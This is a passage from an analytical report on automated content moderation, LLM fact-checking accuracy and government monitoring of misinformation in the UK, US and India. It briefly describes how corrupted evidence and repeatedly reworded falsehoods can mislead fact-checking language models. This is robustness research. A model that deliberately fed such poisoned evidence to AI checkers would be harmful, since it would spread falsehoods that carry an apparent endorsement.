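Meta has since published evidence that it improved. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. It later began to publish its worldwide precision, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

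The fall in mistakes looks much more impressive than the precision figures. At about 91% precision, nearly one removal in ten is still wrong. The fall in mistakes is for the US and the precision figures are global, but the two measures would differ even for the same country. If a company goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 350 removals with 35 mistakes, its mistakes fall by 77%, but the share of its removals that are wrong falls only from 15% to 10%. Most of the improvement comes from removing less. This benefits the people whose posts stay up, but it doesn't show that the system has become much better at telling good posts from bad.

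Meta says it wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all posts published in the third quarter of 2025. People published hundreds of billions of posts in that quarter, so Meta could have wrongly removed hundreds of millions, though the true number may be much lower.

The EU collects records from many more companies through the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must send a reason for each moderation decision. A copy from September 2026 held about 3.8 billion decisions from a six-month period, and platforms had marked 43% of them as fully automated. The true share is probably higher. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions from the second half of 2025 as fully automated, although Meta reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even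 though it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so 30% is not the error rate for all decisions.

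According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts, which is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the removals. If most restored posts were mistakes, and if people who complain are more likely to have been wronged than people who don't, the real error rate lies between the two percentages. Even that range is rough, because some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals.

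Over the same six months, Facebook demoted nearly 9 million posts in the EU because fact-checkers had rated the content false or misleading. Software applied 7 million of those demotions. Users complained about 207,579 and got 9,303 lifted, a success rate of 4.5%, compared with 56% for posts demoted for nudity. One explanation is that fact-checkers choose clear cases and software copies their verdicts correctly. Another is that Facebook's reviewers are better placed to judge whether a photograph contains nudity than to overrule a fact-checker. Either would produce a low success rate, so the rate doesn't show whether the verdicts were right.

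Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 52% of the removals it was able to examine between April 2025 and March 2026, and 63% of decisions to leave content up. It agreed with the platforms more often on misinformation. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 310 complaints about alleged misinformation that platforms had left up. The centre upheld the platform's decision in 214 of these cases and overturned it in 96. It also upheld all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed. Somebody chose to bring each of these cases, often a campaign group, and 12 is a very small number. But the results suggest that platforms miss false content as well as removing true content, and a threshold change that reduces one problem will usually increase the other.

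### Language models as fact-checkers

Most of those error rates cover spam, nudity and scams as well as false claims. Researchers have directly tested the harder task of judging whether claims are true by giving language models claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that uses six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, averaged across the six ratings. Reasoning modes barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

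The test was harsh because a model that answered "True" where PolitiFact said "Mostly true" got no credit. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, GPT-3 scored nearly 70% when it only had to choose between true and false. The 0.90 score is still generous, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. It shows that a model can find and apply a judgement that a person has already made. That is useful against recurring rumours, but no such summary exists for a new rumour, when fast removal would matter most.

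The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. Later ones are considerably more capable but still make things up. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that included the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even when given the source document, these models had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, where a hallucination is a statement that the document does not support. A model that adds facts to a water company's notice could easily find a contradiction that isn't there, although these rates don't measure how often the models would misjudge a social media post.

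Bad evidence can cause more errors than a weak model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in each of four languages, first with good evidence and then with evidence corrupted in several ways. Misleading edits cut the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 80% to 17%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the model's answers largely followed the misleading evidence. Anyone who can fill search results with false articles, as the Pravda network tries to do, can therefore mislead the fact-checker as well as the public.

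Many people already ask X's assistant, Grok, whether a post is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) describe an earlier test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts that users had asked about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok came close to professional performance mainly because the professionals disagreed so often. Many posts may have no settled answer against which to measure an error rate.

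Wack and Warren also collected almost 48,000 requests to Grok from early 2026. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the doubted posts true. In a sample, Perplexity, a rival AI service, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If those verdicts are roughly right, public doubt is a poor sign that a post is false, and a monitor that relies on it will put many true posts under suspicion.

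### Gaps between languages

Models generally judge claims better in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and found that models were significantly weaker in languages with little training data. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) isolated the effect of language by giving eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It scored how well each model separated true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were higher in English by an average of 0.046, and by 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models.

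Part of this gap is fixable, because a model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it in another language. *Fair Fact-Checking* proposes a method that closed 75% of the gap on average and raised one small model's score in Arabic from 0.523, barely better than guessing, to 0.841. Shah found that machine-translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

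The share of automatically removed posts that Facebook later restored varies widely by language, and smaller languages do not consistently fare worse. In the first half of 2025 it was 5.9% in Slovenian, 6.0% in Romanian, 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 24.7% in Maltese. Automated removals may be wrong about half as often in Slovenian as in English, but it is at least as likely that Slovenian users appeal less, or that Facebook has fewer people able to recognise a mistake in Slovenian. Meta cautions that some restored posts were not removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. EU rules require platforms to report accuracy in all 24 official languages, which would help, but only Facebook and Instagram did so for the second half of 2025, while X covered seven.

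### Jokes, news reports and organised complaints

A post can contain a false sentence without asserting it. In 2020 a Facebook user shared a cartoon of a sweating man, with a Turkish flag for a face, choosing between two buttons. The buttons were labelled with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians had deserved it. Facebook removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board reversed the decision in 2021 because the joke was aimed at a government that denies the genocide while also justifying it. A model that processes the labels without recognising the satire will also flag the post as containing a false historical claim.

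Journalists who quote people who lie can also be wrongly treated as endorsing them. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted a report that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools for girls. Meta removed it for praising a banned organisation, and the Oversight Board later overruled the company. A post that quotes a rumour about poisoned water to refute it shares most of its words with the rumour. Longer context helps to tell them apart, which is one reason to expect language models to do better than keyword filters.

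Platforms can't solve this by exempting everything that looks like news, because some fabricated content does too. In March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe ruled on a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. TikTok had left the video up, and it was still online in mid-April.

Organised users can also exploit a model's error rate without changing the model. Suppose a reviewer, human or automated, wrongly removes 2% of the legitimate posts it examines. A critic of the council whose posts are rarely reviewed is unlikely to lose any. But if 40 of the council's supporters report 50 of her old posts and the platform reviews each one, the chance that she loses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The platform may close her account after several such removals. It can make this tactic harder by ignoring the number of complaints and by checking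 whether the people complaining are acting together, as it would for coordinated posting.

The opposite tactic is to keep rewording a falsehood until a checker accepts it. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, warn that an attacker could then publish the claim with the checker's endorsement. They identify 32 risks of automated fact-checking but exclude "illegal surveillance and censorship" as unrelated. Excluding it is defensible for a tool that only answers questions, but much harder to defend once a platform removes posts based on its answers.

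### When the rule is wrong about the world

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it would remove. On 26 May it announced that it would stop removing the claim, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. On the same day, President Biden told US intelligence agencies to report within 90 days on whether the virus had come from an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

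Facebook had been wrong to treat the question as closed, but the reversal did not mean that the claim was true. In August 2021 most of the agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered, and they disagreed about whether it had escaped from a laboratory.

Facebook's rule against claims that the virus was man-made could lead to two kinds of mistake. The first was misreading a post. A laboratory can leak a natural virus, so a post that said only that the virus had leaked did not break the rule, and a better model would wrongly remove fewer such posts. The second was a mistake in the rule itself. Removing a post on 25 May for saying that scientists had built the virus was correct by Facebook's standards, but the same post was acceptable two days later. A better model would not have prevented that removal, and would have found more posts that broke the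 rule.

Precision figures don't capture this second kind of mistake, because Meta counts a removal as correct if the post violated its policy. If a policy forbade claims that the tap water was unsafe, removing a post that said so would count as correct even if the council's test results later proved the claim true.

If platforms all take their facts from one health agency and the agency is mistaken, they will all remove the same true claim, even if each uses an independent model. Relying on the agency may still be sensible, since it will usually know more than the platforms do. But a rule that treats the agency's current view as final makes it harder for people who may show that the view is wrong to be heard.

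### Do people do better?

Defenders of automated review rightly point out that people also make many mistakes. Human reviewers get tired and misread other dialects, and the Grok comparison suggests that even professional fact-checkers often disagree. Models are also improving. Meta reports a test in which its latest language models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. A platform that rejected a better system because it was imperfect would wrongly remove more content.

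Impersonation is a relatively easy test, though, because the celebrity either runs the account or doesn't. Disputed claims about an epidemic rarely have such a clear answer when a system has to judge them. The number of mistakes also depends on how many posts are judged. If a new system makes half as many mistakes per post but judges ten times as many posts, it makes five times as many mistakes overall.

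As models improve, their errors may also overlap more. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models had different developers and designs. Human reviewers working separately are unlikely to misjudge the same post at the same time. With better models, the rate of wrongful removals could therefore fall while the share that happen across platforms at once rises.

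Meta already audits random samples of its decisions, but it checks them against its own policies. To find mistakes like the one about COVID-19, someone would have to take a random sample of posts that platforms removed as false and recheck the claims a year later, when more facts were known.

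## How does monitoring for false claims come to watch government critics?

Officials can end up watching the government's critics without anyone ordering it. An analyst searches for a false claim about a policy, and the search also returns posts by people who simply oppose the policy. In the UK, campaigners have used information law to obtain some of the files this monitoring produced.

### From Russian propaganda to lockdown critics

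After the Salisbury poisonings of March 2018, the British government set up a team to work on disinformation policy. A year later the team became the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), according to Powerbase, an activist wiki that cites a civil servant's evidence to the Covid Inquiry. The unit monitored the 2019 elections and, with good reason, turned to the pandemic in March 2020. In the hearing recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), Sir John Whittingdale, a former minister who had worked with the unit, recalled that false claims about the cause of COVID-19 had led people to attack mobile phone masts.

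The files also contain a good deal of ordinary political speech. Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) draws on scores of freedom of information requests and on dozens of public figures' requests for the data the government held about them. Officials put Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling Boris Johnson a liar, according to Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth*. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* describes a "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" that included a campaigner's tweet sharing a petition from the House of Commons website. Reaction's *Britain exposed as surveillance state* reports that a contractor for the Counter Disinformation Unit flagged Alexandre de Figueiredo, who researches confidence in vaccines, over an argument he made about mass vaccination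 of children. The units also flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, according to the Law Gazette.

Big Brother Watch is campaigning to close the unit, and a name in a file does not show that officials tried to get anything removed. Government press offices have always collected criticism to answer it. Some of the cases also belong to other teams. For example, the Rapid Response Unit, which closed in August 2022, monitored Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, when he complained about a lack of support for businesses. That looks like ordinary press office work, but a press office does not normally file criticism under "disinformation", and it has no special arrangement for asking platforms to review posts. Big Brother Watch also found that one unit pressed the Department of Health to attack newspapers over articles about COVID-19 modelling because it feared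 they would weaken compliance with restrictions, which even accurate articles can do.

The Counter Disinformation Unit had written rules against some of this. It told its analysts not to use people's names as search terms, to report on themes instead of private individuals, and not to refer posts by journalists, political parties or elected officials to platforms. Sustained monitoring of a subject required a minister's agreement, and staff had to review each collection exercise every three to six months. However, the version of these rules given to the Covid Inquiry mentions the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government created only in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what analysts were told in 2020.

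The rules also leave gaps. The ban on referrals does not stop an analyst from summarising an MP's views in an internal report. The examples of people whose posts the unit would not refer leave out academics and campaigners, such as de Figueiredo and the man who shared the petition.

In October 2023 the government renamed the CDU the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), a name DSIT said better reflected its "revised remit". The team now works on threats to national security and public safety. Public safety can cover a lot, even though the new remit sounds narrower. Talitha Rowland, the director responsible, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that during the disorder after the Southport stabbings the team followed disinformation that was "legal but clearly extremely harmful". The team had no specific signs of foreign interference at the time.

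In August 2025 the Telegraph reported that the team had monitored criticism of "two-tier policing", the accusation that police treat some groups more harshly than others. A false story about who committed a stabbing can start a riot, and complaints about the police may spread alongside it. Those complaints are political opinion, but a monitor that follows the whole conversation will collect them too.

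Big Brother Watch says its documents show a 95% drop in "censorship" by the unit after the group's campaign began in 2023. If the figure is right, publicity may have restrained officials without any change in the law. The end of the pandemic probably also explains some of the drop.

### One platform for many departments

The government was meanwhile building software to do this work on a larger scale. The *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021), from DCMS, the culture department that then ran the CDU, sought approval to spend £8.4 million on a system for sharing and analysing data across government. The Home Office, Cabinet Office, Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence supported the bid. The business case proposed piloting "a centralised model with potential to scale up", and its scope included misinformation and "manipulative behaviours" as well as disinformation.

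The result was the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of public contracts, lists an award of £2,344,378 to the AI company Faculty to develop the platform further and keep it running for a year from February 2024. According to DSIT's *Response*, when somebody asked for documents about the platform's scope, the department released contract papers but withheld the discovery report and the operating model. Those two documents would probably reveal the most about how analysts use the platform.

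Big Brother Watch's *Whitehall’s disinformation squad to use AI to identify “problematic” social media posts* (2025) reported campaigners' fears that ministers would use the platform against critics of Labour's policies. Asked in March 2025 what it would monitor, Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, replied that officials used it to analyse narratives about risks to national security and public safety, and that it was "not used to restrict freedom of expression" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*, 2025). Later that month Faculty's chief executive, Warner, wrote in *Fighting back against online foreign interference* (2025) that the company had limited the tool to prevent mission creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. According to Warner, the tool "cannot analyse or target individuals" and cannot determine what is or isn't disinformation.

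Even if both of them are right, the campaigners could still have reason to worry. If the software does not decide what counts as disinformation, an official has to. The pandemic files did not depend on software that targeted individuals either. DSIT accepts in its privacy notice for the platform that the posts it collects may include people's names and political opinions, and in exceptional circumstances it may keep personal data for up to two years. It generally shares its findings in aggregated form, but the recipients can include departments responsible for "impacted policy areas". A department could therefore receive an analysis of the arguments against its own policy. Sharing that analysis would not restrict anyone's expression, so it would be consistent with Clark's answer.

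An outside auditor could test Warner's claim fairly easily by entering an MP's name or account handle and checking whether the system returned that MP's posts. No such audit appears to be public.

The platform's future is unclear. In January 2026 Narayan, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that Faculty was still developing it, and NSOIT was still operating in April. In July Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and returned its digital work to the culture department, DCMS, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, includes the Security and Online Harms directorate, whose director had spoken for NSOIT in April, but does not name NSOIT or the platform.

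On 22 September Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reported that the centre could take over work now spread across several departments. Two months later its remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026).

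If the centre confines itself to hostile states, its remit will be narrower than that of NSOIT, which covers threats to British audiences whoever is behind them. France's VIGINUM has a narrower remit still. Its deputy head told Martin's publication that it acts only on foreign operations that use fake accounts or other coordinated deception, and does not investigate domestic actors or judge whether individual claims are true.

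One proposal would give such a centre more power over individuals than the CDU had. In a RUSI commentary, Sophie Williams-Dunning, Andy Pryce and Jamie MacColl call for a new body or unit that can draw on laws such as the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which governs covert surveillance. The CDU's rules told analysts to avoid "directed surveillance", meaning covert investigations likely to obtain private information about a person. A centre with those powers could identify a foreign operator hiding behind forty accounts, but it would need much stronger safeguards than a list of dos and don'ts for analysts.

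### How the purpose widens

The definition of disinformation loosened as the platform developed. In the 2021 business case, it meant "false and/or manipulated information" spread to deceive. DSIT's later wording mentions only an intent to cause harm. The business case also listed "decreasing trust in government" among the effects of disinformation. Disinformation may often have that effect, but once officials treat distrust as a harm, a post that makes people trust ministers less starts to look like a threat, even if the distrust is deserved.

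Searching by topic can also lead analysts to particular people. Suppose they search for posts that mention the council, tap water and test results, and get 10,000. They don't have time to read them all, so they sort them by reach. This is sensible, because a rumour with no audience does little damage, and the CDU's template for assessing a post included a question about whether the account had high reach. But the top 20 posts will probably come from the local MP, a newspaper and the best-known campaigner, since they have the most followers. The analysts' report would then begin with the council's most prominent critics, even though it is about a narrative and nobody searched for a name.

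A shortage of analysts used to limit how far this could go, but Ball (2026) argues in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that language models have removed that limit. The US National Security Agency used to collect far more than it could analyse. After Edward Snowden revealed its mass collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes, and Ball says the only one it could point to was detecting an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball illustrates the present danger with a hypothetical crackdown on protesters, but his point about analysis doesn't depend on that example. A model can read all 10,000 posts about the tap water and summarise what each author has said before. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, so whether the model does this depends on the operator's rules.

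Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice that the work has spread. Trendall's *Minister rebuffs concern about rebranded anti-disinformation unit* reports that officials refused requests for information about NSOIT partly to protect the government's "relationship with social media platforms". Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* reports that the minister Jonathan Berry resisted a regular report to Parliament on security grounds and said that ministers were the main people scrutinising the team. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had already complained in December 2022 that the government was refusing to let it oversee the CDU. When an MP asked in October 2025 what statutory basis NSOIT had for its work, DSIT described the work but did not name a statute.

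Whittingdale asked in April 2026 how many posts the team had flagged in the past year and what proportion the platforms had removed. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to answer because the figures might help hostile actors judge the team's capacity, but he offered to brief the committee regularly, as far as security allowed. His concern has some merit, since a detailed list of flagged posts would show foreign operators which of their accounts had escaped notice. But an annual total, published a year late, would be of little use to them, and it would let Parliament see whether a team with a narrow remit was making a lot of requests.

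Some tools have more than one purpose from the start. The Government Communication Service uses software called Storyzy to measure how well its communications work, understand public narratives and address possible misinformation, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). A press officer who wants to know why a policy is unpopular and an analyst looking for false claims about it will therefore use the same tool, often on the same posts. Parallel Parliament records that the minister, when asked which narratives the Service had monitored in the previous month, described the software but named no narratives.

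### A new buyer for the same kind of software

A monitoring company can also sell to a customer with different aims. In September 2025 US procurement records showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, had bought five years' access to software from Zignal Labs for $5.7 million. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) carried this story from the news site The Lever. A Zignal pamphlet advertises that the software analyses more than eight billion posts a day and provides "curated detection feeds". The eight billion figure is a sales claim and does not indicate how many posts anyone at ICE reads.

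ICE will pay $1.14 million a year. That is roughly 39 cents per million posts, if the claim of eight billion posts a day (about 2.9 trillion a year) is accurate. Zignal can presumably charge so little because it collects the posts anyway and sells access to many clients. This lets an agency rent a system it would never get the money to build. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025), which reproduces part of an article from The Tech Buzz, lists the Secret Service, the Department of Defense and the government's weather and ocean agency among Zignal's clients.

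In January 2021 the Washington Post reported Zignal's finding that online misinformation about election fraud had fallen by 73% after several platforms suspended Donald Trump. Zignal's earlier work on misinformation does not establish that ICE licensed the same product, or that any agency bought the software to track falsehoods and later used it to monitor immigrants. The purchase does show that tracking misinformation and watching people for immigration enforcement require much the same capability. The British files are better evidence of mission creep, because in that case the government's own disinformation units collected the criticism.

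The contract also does not specify what ICE looks for. The Tech Buzz interpreted the feeds as "essentially automated target lists for deportation". David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the site that such tools would let the government monitor for "viewpoints it doesn't like" on a scale impossible for human reviewers.

Earlier American programmes give some support to his concern. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, which predates the ICE contract, reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued several bulletins on the racial justice protests of 2020. Police in Boston tracked posts by Black Lives Matter protesters and labelled Muslim religious and cultural language "extremist" with no evidence of violence. When Homeland Security's lawyers reviewed its open-source monitoring in 2021, they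 concluded that agents looking for a broad range of threats had gathered "information of limited value". Better software might improve the results, but it would not narrow the range of threats agents look for.

### Do people say less when they think they are watched?

People may stop posting criticism or reading about a sensitive subject because they fear that officials will notice. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. The best-known studies are about a decade old and concern the Snowden revelations, so they are dated as evidence about AI monitoring of public posts.

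In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations of June 2013. He chose the articles using keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had listed for its monitoring of social media. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern, so a general loss of interest in Wikipedia is an unlikely explanation. Interest in terrorism could still have declined for other reasons.

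Elizabeth Stoycheff tested willingness to speak in an experiment with 255 people, also published in 2016. She showed them an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State, and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Among people who considered surveillance justified, the reminder reduced willingness to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular. This suggests that a monitoring programme can discourage speech among the people who support it, but it is a single small experiment that measured what people said they would do.

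Writers reported a similar reaction in a 2013 survey by PEN America, an organisation that defends free expression. About 16% of the more than 500 American writers who answered said they had avoided writing or speaking on a particular topic because of surveillance, and 28% said they had cut back on or avoided social media. PEN's members care more than most people about surveillance, and those who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply.

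It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a team that reads public posts for false claims. People who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write, so the effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a monitor that can ask for a post's removal, or an immigration agency that can deport its author, poses a more direct threat than an intelligence agency. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the CDU, NSOIT or the ICE contract in this way.

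The British files would be a poor place to look for evidence that monitoring discourages people from posting. Many of the people known to be in them are politicians, newspaper columnists and professional campaigners, who are used to public argument and could get press coverage of the monitoring. A nurse who doubts her hospital's figures, or a student on a visa, has more to lose and less ability to publicise a complaint. Researchers could learn more by telling a random half of a large group of ordinary users about a real monitoring programme, then comparing what the two halves posted over the following months.

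## What happens when officials decide what platforms remove?

Officials who want a post taken down can send the platform a formal notice or pressure it informally, without a legal order, which lawyers call jawboning. American courts spent years considering whether officials' emails had caused platforms to remove posts about COVID-19. In India, an officer can send a notice through a government portal, and Facebook or Instagram may hide the post before anyone at the company has looked at it. The British government's referrals are closer to the American practice, because the platform can refuse them.

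### What American officials asked for

During 2021, the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were in regular contact with the large platforms about COVID-19. CDC staff told the platforms which claims about vaccines were false and sent examples. White House staff were blunter, asking Facebook why particular posts were still up and demanding figures on how many people saw content that discouraged vaccination. In April they complained about a video by Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News presenter. Facebook replied that the video did not qualify for removal, but the company still demoted it.

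Facebook told the White House in March 2021 that it was limiting the spread of "often-true content" that might put people off vaccines, such as alarming personal stories. In July President Biden said of the platforms, "They're killing people." Four days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether platforms should be legally liable for false posts. That statement is the best evidence of a threat, because American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users write, and losing that protection would be extremely expensive.

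The officials argued in their defence that they had shared information and made their case, as governments always have, and that the platforms had made their own decisions. COVID-19 killed more than 400,000 Americans that year, so officials had good reason to contradict false claims about vaccines. The platforms also refused many requests, and Facebook had begun removing false claims about the virus in 2020, before Biden took office.

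Facebook's own staff gave evidence for both sides. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, who then ran its global affairs, asked colleagues why they had removed claims that the virus was man-made, under the rule Facebook had dropped that May. One replied by email that the company had been under pressure "from the administration and others" to do more. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to a Republican-led congressional committee that officials had pressed his teams for months, even over jokes, but that the decisions had been Meta's own. The committee had investigated Meta, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure. The 2021 email is better evidence, because its author was explaining a mistake to a colleague.

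### Murthy v. Missouri

Louisiana, Missouri and five people whose posts platforms had restricted sued the Biden administration in 2022. District Judge Terry Doughty sided with them in July 2023 and barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiff must also show that the injury is likely to happen again.

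Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had not managed this. They could rarely link a particular restriction to a particular official's request, because the platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had often started before the officials wrote to them. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes the district court's description of the affair as "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", which the three dissenting justices repeated.

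Jawboning can affect many people while almost none of them can prove it, because it is hard to show that an official's request caused a removal. Suppose an official sends a platform 100 posts and it removes 40. The official can point to the other 60 as evidence that the platform made its own decisions. But if the platform would have removed 25 of the 40 anyway, the request caused the other 15 removals. To find that number, someone would have to compare the 100 posts with similar ones that no official had mentioned, and the platform holds the data. Even then, the author of a removed post could not tell whether hers was among the 15.

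A month before *Murthy v. Missouri*, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not use threats to make it punish or suppress speech on their behalf.

### The consent decree of March 2026

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* sets out the terms. The Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with legal, regulatory or economic penalties to make them remove or demote protected speech. They also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. The decree covers only the plaintiffs' accounts and lasts ten years, although some reports call it permanent. The government admitted no wrongdoing.

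Under the decree, the three agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, provided they attach no threat. A CDC official could send Facebook test results that contradict a post about tap water, but could not add that the company would face an investigation if it left the post up. An angry email every morning for a month that never mentioned a penalty would be harder to classify. Much of the 2021 correspondence was like that, so the decree might not have prevented it. The decree also does not cover the White House, which had sent the most forceful messages.

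The settlement is weak evidence about what happened in 2021, because by 2026 the plaintiffs and the government they were suing agreed about the main accusation, and neither had much interest in defending the former officials. On his first day back in office, President Trump had issued an executive order accusing his predecessor's officials of censoring Americans through the platforms.

Alex Berenson, a writer critical of COVID-19 vaccines, said that the Biden administration had induced Twitter to suppress his speech. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden Administration’s Alleged Social Media Coercion* (2026) quotes a senior official who said the settlement of Berenson's case "proves such injustices are over", but a settlement ends a case without a court testing the evidence. The 20,000 pages of documents that Louisiana says its lawsuit uncovered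 are a better basis for judging the officials. Louisiana's attorney general also lists the blocking of the Hunter Biden laptop story among the abuses, but platforms blocked it in October 2020, when Trump was president.

### Pressure from the Trump administration

The Trump administration has itself asked platforms to remove content. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had taken down a large group after "outreach" from the Justice Department. She said people had used it to expose and target immigration agents in Chicago. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm. Earlier that month Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it.

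The arguments are much like those of 2021. Officials said lives were at risk, the company said it had applied its own rules, and critics said the government had suppressed lawful speech. The 2021 campaign lasted much longer and covered a whole subject of public debate, but Bondi openly took credit for the removal, which makes it easier to link the removal to a request. The consent decree would not have applied, because it doesn't bind the Justice Department.

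The administration also put pressure on people who study or oppose misinformation. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on the subject, saying it would not fund work that could be used to infringe free speech. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the heads of two groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor Americans.

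A visa ban is a penalty, so if officials impose one because of what somebody has said about moderation, it raises much the same free-speech problem as threatening a platform for leaving a post up. A government may still choose what research to fund, and foreign campaigns to change American platforms' rules are a fair subject for complaint.

### How a notice travels through Sahyog

India's Home Ministry launched the Sahyog portal in 2024, after the Delhi High Court noted that platforms needed to comply faster with official requests. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) runs it. According to an analysis by the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), an Indian digital rights group, the portal connects authorised agencies, platforms and internet providers in one system. Central ministries, state governments and police forces can send notices through it.

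In India, each authority sends removal notices to platforms through officers it has authorised. Since November 2025, police notices have had to come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector-general. Notices must also give a legal basis and identify the content, but in practice police complaints can be less specific. The Wire, citing a report in The Hindu, describes a one-page complaint from police in Goa that accused an Instagram account of defaming "prominent persons" such as the state's chief minister, without citing any individual post. Meta blocked the account, which had more than 150,000 followers, in India.

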